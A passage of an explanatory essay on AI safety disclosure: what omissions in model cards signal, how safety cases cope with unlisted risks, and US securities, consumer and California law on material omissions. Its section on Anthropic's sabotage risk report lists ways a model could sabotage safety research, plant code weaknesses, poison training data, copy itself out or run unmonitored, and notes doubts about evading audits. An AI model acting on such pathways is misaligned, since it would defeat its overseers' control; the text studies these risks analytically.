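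The dispute continued into the summer, when Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that lawmakers had complained about the delay. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5.

This reply rules out the most innocent explanation in Dye's model, that the developer had nothing to report, because both Google and outsiders had run tests. If Google had faced no drawbacks to publishing, sceptical readers should have inferred that the results were very bad.

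Google's schedule is another explanation for the delay. If a company always waits until a model is generally available to publish its results, it delays good and bad results alike, so readers can infer nothing from the delay. But this holds only if the company fixed the schedule before it knew the results. Google published the April card after the release and the first criticism, so the card alone cannot show that the schedule was fixed in advance. Google also decides when a model stops being a preview, and people were already using this one.

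According to the AI Agent Index, Google later found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not crossed its safety framework's thresholds for model autonomy, uplift (added help to someone misusing the model) or instrumental reasoning, which the Index lists under deceptive alignment. By Google's own account, then, a reader who had taken the missing report as proof of a crossed threshold would have been wrong. But the detailed report came months later, too late to help customers decide whether to use the model.

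A developer can limit what readers may presume, as Google did with its April card. Google wrote that further reports on dangerous capabilities were coming, so readers could not reasonably treat the card as complete on that subject. Without that notice, the card would have been more misleading, even with the same results.

### Missing documents in 2026

By 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic routinely published cards for their leading models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose card was last updated on February 19, 2026, and smaller or more specialised models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and an audio model. The page gives the date of each card's latest update, so readers can't tell from it whether the card was available when Google released the model.

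A missing system card for a leading model is more suspicious now than it would be if few companies published them, because readers know that a large developer has the staff and tests to produce one. Few agents have their own system card, so a reader who finds none for a particular agent learns little about how it compares with others, but still has no evidence that it is safe.

Readers of the leading developers' model cards now have to look for items that appear in one card but not the next. Such a gap is unusually informative because the earlier card proves that the developer could run the test or collect the figure. For example, Anthropic dropped contamination details and AI21 Labs dropped energy figures. Neither omission proves that the newer figures were worse, but not knowing how to measure them is unlikely to explain either.

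OpenAI was more open about its Anti-Scheming and Memory tests, because it announced their removal in advance. Readers know its reason and can watch for the tests to return. If several more cards appear without them, that reason will become less convincing.

### Innocent reasons and how to recognise them

Haste is the easiest innocent explanation to recognise, because a late document eventually appears. Readers can compare its publication date with the date the developer promised and check whether the developer ran the tests before release. A developer short of time can publish a list of its tests on release day and add the results later. If it has published neither by its own deadline, haste becomes a weak explanation.

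Security can justify withholding details that would help an attacker, such as the prompts that defeated a safeguard or the steps in a test on biological weapons, but it rarely justifies withholding the conclusion. Google published its judgment on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed each threshold, and that judgment doesn't show readers how to misuse the model. When a developer marks a redaction, readers know that a passage was removed, but they need an outside reviewer to confirm why.

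Trade secrets are harder to judge because readers cannot see what disclosure would cost. Smith's lecture models publishing as having a cost, c, measured on the same scale as the score. A developer with score t is indifferent between publishing and hiding it when the score minus the cost equals the average of the hidden scores. If scores are evenly spread from zero, that means t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, developers hide every score below 0.2, even though readers know the test was run. A developer with a stronger commercial reason for secrecy could therefore be hiding a wider range of results.

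Firms may also have the most to lose from disclosing their best results. Smith describes models in which good news attracts competitors or leads some other outsider to act against the firm. In one of them, firms disclose only moderate results. An AI developer might similarly withhold an unexpectedly strong capability that could excite customers but also alarm regulators. A claim of trade secrecy is less plausible if several competitors publish the same item, although a company with an unusual training method may have more to protect. Trade secrecy also explains a missing description of training data better than it explains a missing score on a standard safety test.

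Legal risk is the least informative explanation for a missing result. A company's lawyers may advise against publishing a result because a customer could later use it in court, and this risk is usually greatest when the result is bad. Readers therefore can't tell from the omission alone whether the company was following legal advice or hiding a bad result. Legal risk can also encourage disclosure, since Smith notes that managers may fear being sued for failing to report bad news promptly. Which pressure is stronger depends on when the law makes a developer liable for saying nothing.

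## How a safety case deals with risks it has not listed

Readers can be suspicious of a missing test only if they can name it, and they cannot name a test for a risk that nobody has thought of. An unidentified risk threatens a safety case's conclusion, because the developer can show that a system is safe enough only if it has considered every serious way the system could cause harm.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

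A safety case divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for test results or records to support directly. It also includes an argument that the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

Suppose Larkfield writes a safety case for the law firm that wants to use Wren. Its main claim is that Wren is safe enough to handle lawyers' email. Two smaller claims support it: that attackers cannot use Wren to extract confidential messages, and that Wren's drafts do not misstate what clients have agreed. The evidence is the injection test, in which Wren resisted 98% of attacks, and a lawyer's check of 500 drafts. Larkfield argues that Wren could seriously harm the firm only in these two ways, so if it does neither, it is safe enough. Larkfield has evidence for both smaller claims, but none that these are the only ways Wren could seriously harm the firm.

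A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim. For example, the firm's adviser might object that Larkfield ran the injection test without a calendar connected. Larkfield could repeat the test with one connected. If resistance fell to 71%, the defeater would be confirmed, and Larkfield would have to block calendar access or give up the claim. Some doubts, such as whether attackers will invent new methods, cannot be settled before release. Larkfield can accept this as a residual doubt and record why it considers it tolerable, so that whoever approves Wren knows what they are accepting.

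A full record of defeaters shows which doubts the developer considered, how it answered them and which remain. But it omits any doubt that nobody raised, such as one about how Wren handles email threads that mix two languages.

### Why the developer carries the burden

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. It describes them as part of a style of regulation in which the regulator sets a goal and the company must show how its design meets it. The company therefore carries the burden of persuasion, which makes sense because it chose the design, while outsiders may learn of a hazard only after it has hurt someone.

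Someone who challenges a federal agency's record starts with a presumption against them, whereas a critic of a safety case needs only to raise a plausible defeater, which the developer then has to answer. The developer should also have to give reasons for believing that the list of risks is long enough, even if the critic has not found a missing risk. This is difficult to enforce in practice because few reviewers will reject a safety case for omitting a risk they cannot name.

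AI companies have accepted the burden of proof in principle. In 2024, Anthropic described some of the commitments in its safety framework as "affirmative safety cases", though it admitted it was not yet obvious how to write one that ruled out certain threats from models with sophisticated strategic abilities. Where no regulator has to approve a release, however, the company also decides whether it has met that burden.

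### Searching for defeaters

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies an established method called Assurance 2.0 to a published template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause serious cyber harm. The template's main claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The claims below it are that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. An unlisted risk would weaken the case most at the second of these claims, which has to cover methods that nobody has described yet. Feakins and colleagues object that the template places evidence directly under the claim about novel attacks without explaining why the evidence is enough.

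Because developers have blind spots about their own systems, Barrett and colleagues want people inside and outside the company to challenge the safety case specifically to find flaws. An ordinary reviewer might check only whether each step follows from the last, and a case can pass that check even if its list of risks is far too short. A reviewer whose job is to find flaws has a reason to look for missing risks as well.

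Developers also have to decide which doubts to pursue. Barrett and colleagues would rank them by how much each could lower confidence in the main claim, whether it could break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be correct and how much work it would take to resolve. Larkfield would start with the doubt about the calendar, which is serious, plausible and easy to test. A general worry that the list is too short would probably rank low, because nobody can say how likely it is to be correct and the work of resolving it has no obvious end.

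Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method to put probabilities on the smallest claims. Normally, experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and revise their estimates over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with language models. Outsiders can repeat the exercise and may be able to follow the reasoning more easily than a human expert's private judgment. The paper recommends investigating the approach further and reports that credible numbers were hard to obtain.

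A repeatable estimate can still be wrong. Language models learn from much of the same text, so a panel of them could all overlook the same risk and still agree closely. A reader might mistake that agreement for confidence. The panel also estimates probabilities only for claims that someone has already written down, so its estimates cannot show that a claim is missing.

### The eight pathways in Anthropic's report

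Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, which the evaluation organisation METR has reviewed, has the structure of a safety case. Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". The report does not cover harm in which people's deliberate misuse plays a central part, so the absence of terrorist use from its list of risks does not make the list incomplete.

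The conclusion depends on four general claims. Anthropic argues that its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals, and that its tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals. It also argues that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests, and that the model is too limited in secret reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm while people are monitoring it. Anthropic does not consider any one of these claims enough to rule out dangerous goals.

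Anthropic argues that its training tasks are too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. It knew of no precise definition of "narrow", so it gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, details of every training environment and asked it to score each one from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the environment was very likely to encourage power-seeking or sweeping goals. The model failed to score a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18. A challenger could object that the worst environment may be among those without a score, or that a closely related model may have missed what was wrong. Readers can raise these objections only because Anthropic disclosed how it did the grading.

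Anthropic raises some defeaters itself. One is that a model could be so cautious that it did nothing suspicious for months after release, and then its good behaviour would prove very little. Anthropic answers that current models are very unlikely to adopt this strategy without earlier failures that would have given warning. It also concedes that it has a weaker case against dangerous goals that appear only in unusual situations, and it allows for some remaining risk from them.

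Anthropic then applies the general claims to eight pathways by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. For each one, it estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex its actions would have to be, and rates how much the model's apparent lack of motive can reassure readers.

| Pathway | Frequency and complexity of the actions | Reassurance from lack of motive |
|---|---|---|
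| Doing safety research badly on purpose, in many small ways | High frequency, low complexity | Strong |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Low frequency, high complexity | Moderate |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to use | Low frequency, high complexity | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate frequency, moderate complexity | Strong |
| Copying itself to an outside server and running there | Low frequency, high complexity | Moderate |
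| Running an unmonitored copy inside Anthropic | Moderate frequency, high complexity | Moderate |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate |
| Distorting the information that reaches government decision-makers | High frequency, moderate complexity | Strong |

Just before listing eight pathways, Anthropic says it expects them to be "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance against catastrophe overall. After going through all eight, it adds that many other routes exist and that it does not believe anyone understands their range deeply. It makes a narrower claim instead of arguing that its list is sufficient, saying that the eight, together with other pathways that have similar risk factors and remedies, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk".

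Relying on evidence about a model's goals is a sensible way to deal with unlisted risks, because that evidence applies beyond the listed pathways. If Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goals, it has no more reason to follow an unlisted ninth pathway than the eight listed ones. The argument is weaker for harm that requires no dangerous goal. Anthropic's description of the threat includes innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, and evidence about a model's goals gives little assurance that it will not make them.

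The claim also has less support than the others. Anthropic says it expects the overwhelming majority of the risk to involve these eight outcomes or similar ones, but its short passage on other pathways doesn't describe any search for a ninth. A list of the pathways its staff considered and rejected, with reasons, would give a challenger something to test.

Near the end of the report, a table lists 13 claims on which Anthropic's assessment depends, with examples of what would cast doubt on each. For instance, a study showing that a comparable model could evade every audit method would undermine Anthropic's trust in the audit. The table does not include the claim that the eight pathways are representative, and its examples do not include the discovery of a new pathway. This may be because Anthropic drew up the table to decide whether its argument still holds for later models. But an outsider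 who discovered a ninth pathway could not tell from the table whether Anthropic would reopen the report.

### What 95% confidence in each claim adds up to

Anthropic rates its reasons as strong, moderate or weak and does not attach probabilities to them. Suppose, however, that a reader is 95% confident in each of eight claims, one for each pathway, that the pathway poses no serious risk. If the claims are independent, the probability that all eight are true is

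0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

The reader should therefore be only 66% confident that all eight are true. To be 95% confident of that, the reader would need about 99.4% confidence in each.

Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in a small, seven-component fragment of their cyber safety case required about 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that anyone can be so sure of claims about uncertain future events, and they expect high confidence to be even harder to reach for a full safety case. They add that the result applies to independent claims that must all be true. A developer that supports one claim with several lines of argument might reach higher confidence.

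Another method, called the sum of doubts, adds up the assessor's doubts about each claim. If the assessor has 5% doubt about each of eight claims, the total is 40%, so confidence that all eight are true is at least 60%, however the claims are related.

The claims about Anthropic's eight pathways are not independent, because most of them rest on the same findings about training, goals and capabilities. Suppose there is a 4% chance that one of these shared findings is wrong and all eight claims fail. Otherwise, each claim has a separate 1% chance of failing. Confidence in any single claim is still about 95% (0.96 × 0.99), but confidence in all eight is about 89% (0.96 × 0.99⁸). This is higher than the 66% for independent claims because the claims tend to fail together, which also means that a single mistake could expose all eight pathways at once.

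None of these figures accounts for pathways that Anthropic overlooked. The 66% is the probability that all eight written claims are true. To account for unlisted pathways, the reader has to add a claim that no serious pathway is missing and decide how likely that claim is to be true. At 90%, the total falls to about 60%, and at 50% it falls to about 33%. No one has a track record for estimating that probability.

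Low total confidence in a safety case does not mean that a catastrophe is likely. Barrett and colleagues compare it to confidence in a weather forecaster who has been right 19 times out of 20 when predicting sun. The 95% measures the forecaster's reliability, and if a forecast fails, the day may just be cloudy. Similarly, if a claim in a safety case fails, the developer has lost its reason for ruling out a harm, but the harm may never happen.

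A developer can also become more confident by claiming less. It is easier to defend the claim that serious cyber harm has at most a certain probability than the claim that there is no cyber risk. Anthropic likewise claimed to cover the vast majority of the risk, not all of it. A reader comparing two safety cases therefore needs to compare what the developers claimed as well as how sure they are. Standards specify how much assurance is enough for car electronics and aircraft software. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves.

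### Estimating the problems nobody found

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they have not seen. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, and later count how many fish in a second catch have marks. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many faults remain after two people inspect a program separately.

Suppose Ana and Ben each review a safety case without speaking to one another. Ana finds 20 problems, Ben finds 15, and 10 problems are on both lists. Ben found 10 of Ana's 20, so he seems to find about half of the problems that exist. If so, his 15 are half of the total:

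total ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different problems, so about 5 remain unseen. This estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If both had found 8 of the same problems, the estimate would be 10 or 11 unseen, and with 12 in common it would be 2.

The calculation assumes that Ben is no more likely to find a problem Ana found than one she missed. This is rarely true of two people with similar training who read the same document. Suppose the safety case has 40 problems, 20 obvious and 20 subtle. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of noticing any obvious problem and a 10% chance of noticing any subtle one. On average, each finds 20 problems, and about 16 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 24 problems, with roughly 1 missed by both reviewers, when they actually missed about 16.

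The estimate stays the same however many risks there are that neither reviewer could recognise, perhaps because the evidence for them is in files they never received. But if Ana reviewed mainly the cyber sections and Ben mainly the biology sections, few problems would appear on both lists, and the formula would greatly overestimate the number of unseen problems.

When both reviewers have read the whole document, the safest approach is to treat the estimate of unseen problems as a minimum, so a low estimate is weak evidence that the list is complete. A high estimate is still a good reason to keep looking. Reviewers should also count missing pathways separately from smaller faults, or a long list of badly worded sentences could hide that they agreed on none of the serious omissions.

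No AI developer appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for a safety case or risk report, although it would take little work. Anthropic already gives an internal stress-testing team and some outside reviewers access to the unredacted text of its report. If each group wrote down its objections before talking to the other, Anthropic could publish how many objections each group raised and how many both raised, without revealing anything confidential.

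### The Nimrod aircraft

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet in the years before the accident. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, considered the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident, but concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers.

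Haddon-Cave attributed much of the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to search for hazards, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems presented its work as finished in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that BAE did not tell its customer, the Ministry of Defence, how many hazards remained in these categories. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports.

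The adviser presumed that the safety case was complete, but anyone who had opened the reports and counted the unfinished hazards on the list could have rebutted that presumption. A reader should therefore check how many of the listed risks the developer has dealt with before worrying about unlisted ones.

Anthropic also relies partly on past experience, arguing that people have used its earlier models widely, including for high-stakes work, without seeing the warning signs that dangerous goals would probably produce. It is more careful than the Nimrod's reviewers were, because it explains that the argument works only while each new model resembles the last and people keep looking for trouble, and that the argument cannot show that all future models will be safe. The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were real evidence too, but they could not reveal hazards whose triggering conditions had not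 yet occurred.

### Whether AI safety cases are only "paper safety"

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what an organisation has already decided. They fear that AI developers could produce such cases, because published work on AI safety cases concentrates on the moment of deployment. By then the model exists, and the developer argues that it is safe because testing has found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aerospace, where a lack of crashes in testing is not enough to show that a plane is safe, and engineers also reduce danger through decisions they make from the start.

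In the older tradition, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and update it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, assess and control them, set an acceptable level of risk and formally record all of this. Starting early is likely to make the list of hazards more complete, because a team that asks what could go wrong at every design decision has many more chances to notice a hazard than one that starts with a finished model. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a new architecture that performs better but makes a model's chain of thought harder to read, a risk managers could weigh before anyone builds the model. They also object to separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because a hazard may arise from the way one stage affects another.

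Some of the researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise had partly anticipated this. Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of the founding papers on AI safety cases, noted that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues and Hilton and colleagues also discussed steps before deployment, though Feakins and colleagues think they did so in too little detail. Defenders of the current approach can also point out that advanced AI is new, so nobody can draw on decades of failures to list its hazards. Feakins and colleagues accept that the field is new but think it can still use established methods. Barrett and colleagues found it very difficult to obtain credible numbers, but they believe that the attempt leads developers to write better safety cases.

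Other critics doubt that safety cases are useful at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence, while Bowen and colleagues interpret the approach as allowing developers to stop testing once they have one compelling argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that engineers in safety-critical industries keep evaluating a system after they release it.

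That answers Bowen and colleagues well, because they seem to have misunderstood what the method requires, but it is less convincing against Greenblatt. The people behind the Nimrod safety case worked in an industry with long experience of the method, yet they still used it to confirm what they already believed. Starting earlier gives a team more chances to find a hazard but no more motivation to look for one.

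### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for what it does. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

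This would move the argument into development, as Feakins and colleagues wanted. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. A developer that followed them would still need another safety case before release, and someone would have to check for hazards that neither case covered.

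*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of the requirements. The documentation must explain how the developer will discourage bad behaviour during training, contain the model and monitor it. A member of another team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently assessing the risk, and the training team must respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run.

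The dissent report is a search for defeaters, and the vetoes put the burden of persuasion on the training team, which has to convince every one of these leaders. But the dissenter and the leaders all work for OpenAI. Barrett and colleagues recommend including challengers from outside the developer, because employees are likely to share its blind spots. OpenAI's guidelines would let internal oversight bodies see the safety case and give auditors enough access to verify it. In November 2026, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI described their work as complementing its safety cases.

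OpenAI's post includes the heading "Residual risk completeness". The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, responded that he still worries about "the enumeration pattern", apparently meaning the habit of working through a list. He called the guidelines a good list of aspirations and far better than current practice, but did not think following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give the board and technical staff vetoes, so that the power to stop a run would not rest with one level of management.

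The guidelines include one measure that works without a complete list of risks. According to 卜, OpenAI would need a plan for pausing all affected training as soon as someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security weakness. Nobody has to predict the problem, as long as someone notices it in time and recognises that it undermines the argument. This is easier if the safety case states what it depends on. Anthropic's table of 13 claims would be useful for this, particularly if it also included the claim that the eight pathways are representative.

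OpenAI was putting the guidelines into practice internally when it published them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI had introduced safety cases as one of its new processes by November 18. If OpenAI published the dissent reports along with the training team's replies, outsiders could see which risks the team had missed until a colleague raised them, and could more easily judge how complete the safety cases are. If two people wrote separate dissent reports for each run, readers could also compare the two lists and estimate how many problems both had missed.

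## Which omissions are material and who has to prove them

An omission is material if the missing fact would change what a reasonable reader concludes or decides. No system card or safety case can contain everything its developer knows, and most of what developers leave out would not change anyone's decision. American courts have developed the idea of materiality mainly for investors, who also depend on documents from companies whose files they cannot see.

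### When a missing fact is material

The usual test comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a Supreme Court case about a document asking shareholders to approve the sale of their company's assets. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, disclosing the fact would likely have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available to the shareholder.

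A lower court had asked only whether a shareholder might consider the omitted fact important. The Supreme Court thought this standard too low, because companies that feared liability would bury shareholders in trivial information. A developer could do the same by listing every crashed test run in a system card, and readers would struggle to find the few results they needed.

The total mix includes what the rest of the document discloses. In *TSC*, a shareholder complained that the company had not fully described how much influence the buyer already had over it. The company had disclosed that the buyer owned 34% of the shares and had nominated half the directors, so the Court refused to treat the missing details as automatically material. Similarly, omitting the 71% resistance that Larkfield measured with a calendar connected would matter less if its card had warned that calendar access makes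 Wren much easier to attack.

*Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) applied the test to uncertain events. Basic had publicly denied merger talks that were under way. The Supreme Court held that the materiality of a possible merger depends on how likely the merger is and how much it would matter to the company.

The same reasoning helps with a test result that may be wrong. Suppose Larkfield's engineers were 70% sure that a faulty set-up caused the 71% figure, and that if they were right, Wren resists 98% of attacks with a calendar too. The expected share of successful attacks is then

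0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 29% = 10.1%

The law firm that wanted to install Wren accepts a rate of at most 5%, so the calendar run is material to it even though the result is probably wrong. The firm would have to be about 89% sure of the fault before the expected rate fell to 5%.

Courts can assume that all investors want to know what a share is worth, but readers use a system card to make many different decisions. A customer who never connects a calendar would not care about the 71% result, but most of Wren's customers do connect one, so a court could reasonably decide that the result matters to the ordinary customer.

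### Half-truths and pure omissions

A company can omit a material fact without breaking the law. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a claim against Macquarie, whose subsidiary stored fuel oil containing close to 3% sulphur. In 2016, a UN agency adopted a 0.5% cap for shipping fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In 2018, it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, and its share price fell 41%.

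Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which bans untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make a company's statements misleading. The Court unanimously held that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. A pure omission is silence in circumstances that give it no special meaning. An investor who sues over an omission under this rule must therefore identify a statement and show how the missing fact made it misleading.

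Another regulation, Item 303, requires companies to report known trends likely to affect their business. Moab, supported by the US government, argued that investors know about this duty, so a gap in the filing can mislead them even if no particular statement does. This comes close to a presumption of completeness, since readers could assume that a company has included whatever the law requires. The Court rejected the argument because it would have left the words "statements made" without effect and turned a rule against fraud into a general duty of disclosure. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share trading, can still enforce Item 303.

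The rule is stricter for registration statements, which companies file before they sell new shares to the public. Under Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable if it leaves out a material fact that the law requires it to include. An investor can sue over the omission without identifying a misleading statement, and generally need not prove that the company meant to deceive.

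If a court applied *Macquarie*'s distinction to Larkfield's card, the result would depend on the wording. "Wren resisted 98% of attacks" is a half-truth if customers would take it to describe normal use. "Wren resisted 98% of attacks with no calendar connected" is much safer for Larkfield, because readers can see what the figure covers. If Larkfield never mentioned prompt injection, that would be a pure omission. A developer that publishes less can therefore face less legal risk than one that publishes an incomplete result. Section 11(a) avoids this problem by setting in advance what a company has to disclose.

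### Deceptive omissions in consumer law

Consumer protection law is closer to the situation of Larkfield's customers, who are not its shareholders. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, an omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choice or use of a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller intended to deceive.

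The FTC also presumes that some omissions are material, including those about safety and those where the seller knew or should have known that ordinary consumers needed the information to evaluate the product. A developer that left out a poor safety result would then have to explain why customers would not have cared. Securities law is harder for the challenger, because an investor normally has to prove materiality.

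Pure omissions are harder to classify as deception. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC considered tractors whose fuel could spurt out and catch fire when someone opened the tank. The company had known of the danger but had not warned owners adequately. The FTC classified this failure as a pure omission and held that it was unfair but not deceptive. It was unfair because it caused serious injuries that owners could not reasonably have avoided, and no benefit outweighed those injuries.

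The FTC added that silence can be deceptive when the sale of a product implies that it is fit for ordinary use. Connecting a calendar is an ordinary use of Wren, so a customer could argue that Larkfield implied doing so was reasonably safe, even if the card never mentioned calendars. The argument would not work for a rare set-up that customers had no reason to expect Larkfield to support.

The FTC is now investigating AI developers under these powers. It opened the investigation in summer 2026 and confirmed it publicly on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told ABC that the investigation concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). As of October 1, the FTC had not said whether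 it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

In mid-October, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, relying partly on an unnamed source quoted by Axios, reports that the agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing and privacy materials. The marketing materials could matter because a half-truth case requires a statement that was misleading without the omitted fact. Public accounts of the subpoenas do not mention system cards.

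Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that eight states brought claims of this kind against OpenAI on October 14, alleging that it promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. If the states can prove the promotion, they do not need to argue that OpenAI had a general duty to publish everything it knew. OpenAI answered that it had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving them. No court has ruled on the claims.

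### California's law on AI documents

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, regulates AI safety documents directly. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It has the most requirements for "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only they have to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

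California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires every covered developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

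The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill before its final passage, puts the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful supervision, or escaping control. A leak of a law firm's email would not qualify, so Larkfield could leave the calendar run out of the report even if it were a large frontier developer.

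Within that range, the developer still has considerable choice. It only has to publish summaries of the assessments it carried out under its own framework. If that framework calls for few assessments, the developer can publish a short report that is still complete under the law.

The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not cover a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must be met, so an honest belief does not protect a developer if a little checking would have shown it to be wrong. Larkfield's engineers may have sincerely blamed the calendar result on a fault, but relying on that explanation without repeating the test was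 hardly reasonable.

The section does not specify who has to prove good faith. The ban "does not apply" to reasonable statements made in good faith. This wording resembles an exception, and courts often expect the party relying on an exception to prove it. But the committee's analysis describes the provision as a clarification that such a statement is not a "materially false or misleading statement". A developer could cite this to argue that the state has to prove bad faith or unreasonableness.

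California allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator can compare the two versions. The rule does not require a developer to keep the results of a test it never included in the document, so a redaction can leave better evidence than an unmarked omission.

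SB 53 sets a maximum civil penalty for large developers of $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it, so a customer who relied on a misleading system card cannot sue under this law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to answer the bill's opponents, and also added the good-faith exception and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

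### How an unmentioned test could escape the ban

Suppose a large developer tests whether its model can carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. The model succeeds on 1 of 10 simulated networks with ordinary tools, and on 7 of 10 with hacking software that anyone can download. The developer decides the second test was unrepresentative and leaves it out of the system card.

If the developer writes, "The model completed 1 of 10 simulated attacks," but leaves out the result of another test, it has published a half-truth. The figure is correct, but readers will probably take it as a fair measure of what the model can do. The missing result is material because it would change their view of the risk. The Attorney General could cite the sentence as the misleading statement, and the developer would have to defend its decision to ignore the other test.

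If the developer writes only that it assesses cyber risk before release, there is much less for the missing test to contradict. The statement is true but gives no information about the model's success rate. A court that followed *Macquarie* would probably treat the missing test as a pure omission, which the ban on misleading statements does not cover.

The developer could still have broken the separate duty to summarise the results of its assessments. This duty resembles Section 11(a) because the state can show that a legally required entry is missing. But it applies only if the test was part of an assessment under the developer's framework. A developer could describe the 7-in-10 result as informal exploration, and outsiders would need its test plans and internal messages to show otherwise.

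Requiring a summary also makes half-truths easier to prove, because readers can reasonably expect a developer's published summary of its results to reflect the worst ones. No court appears to have decided how broadly this argument applies, and a California court interpreting a state law would not have to follow *Macquarie*.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

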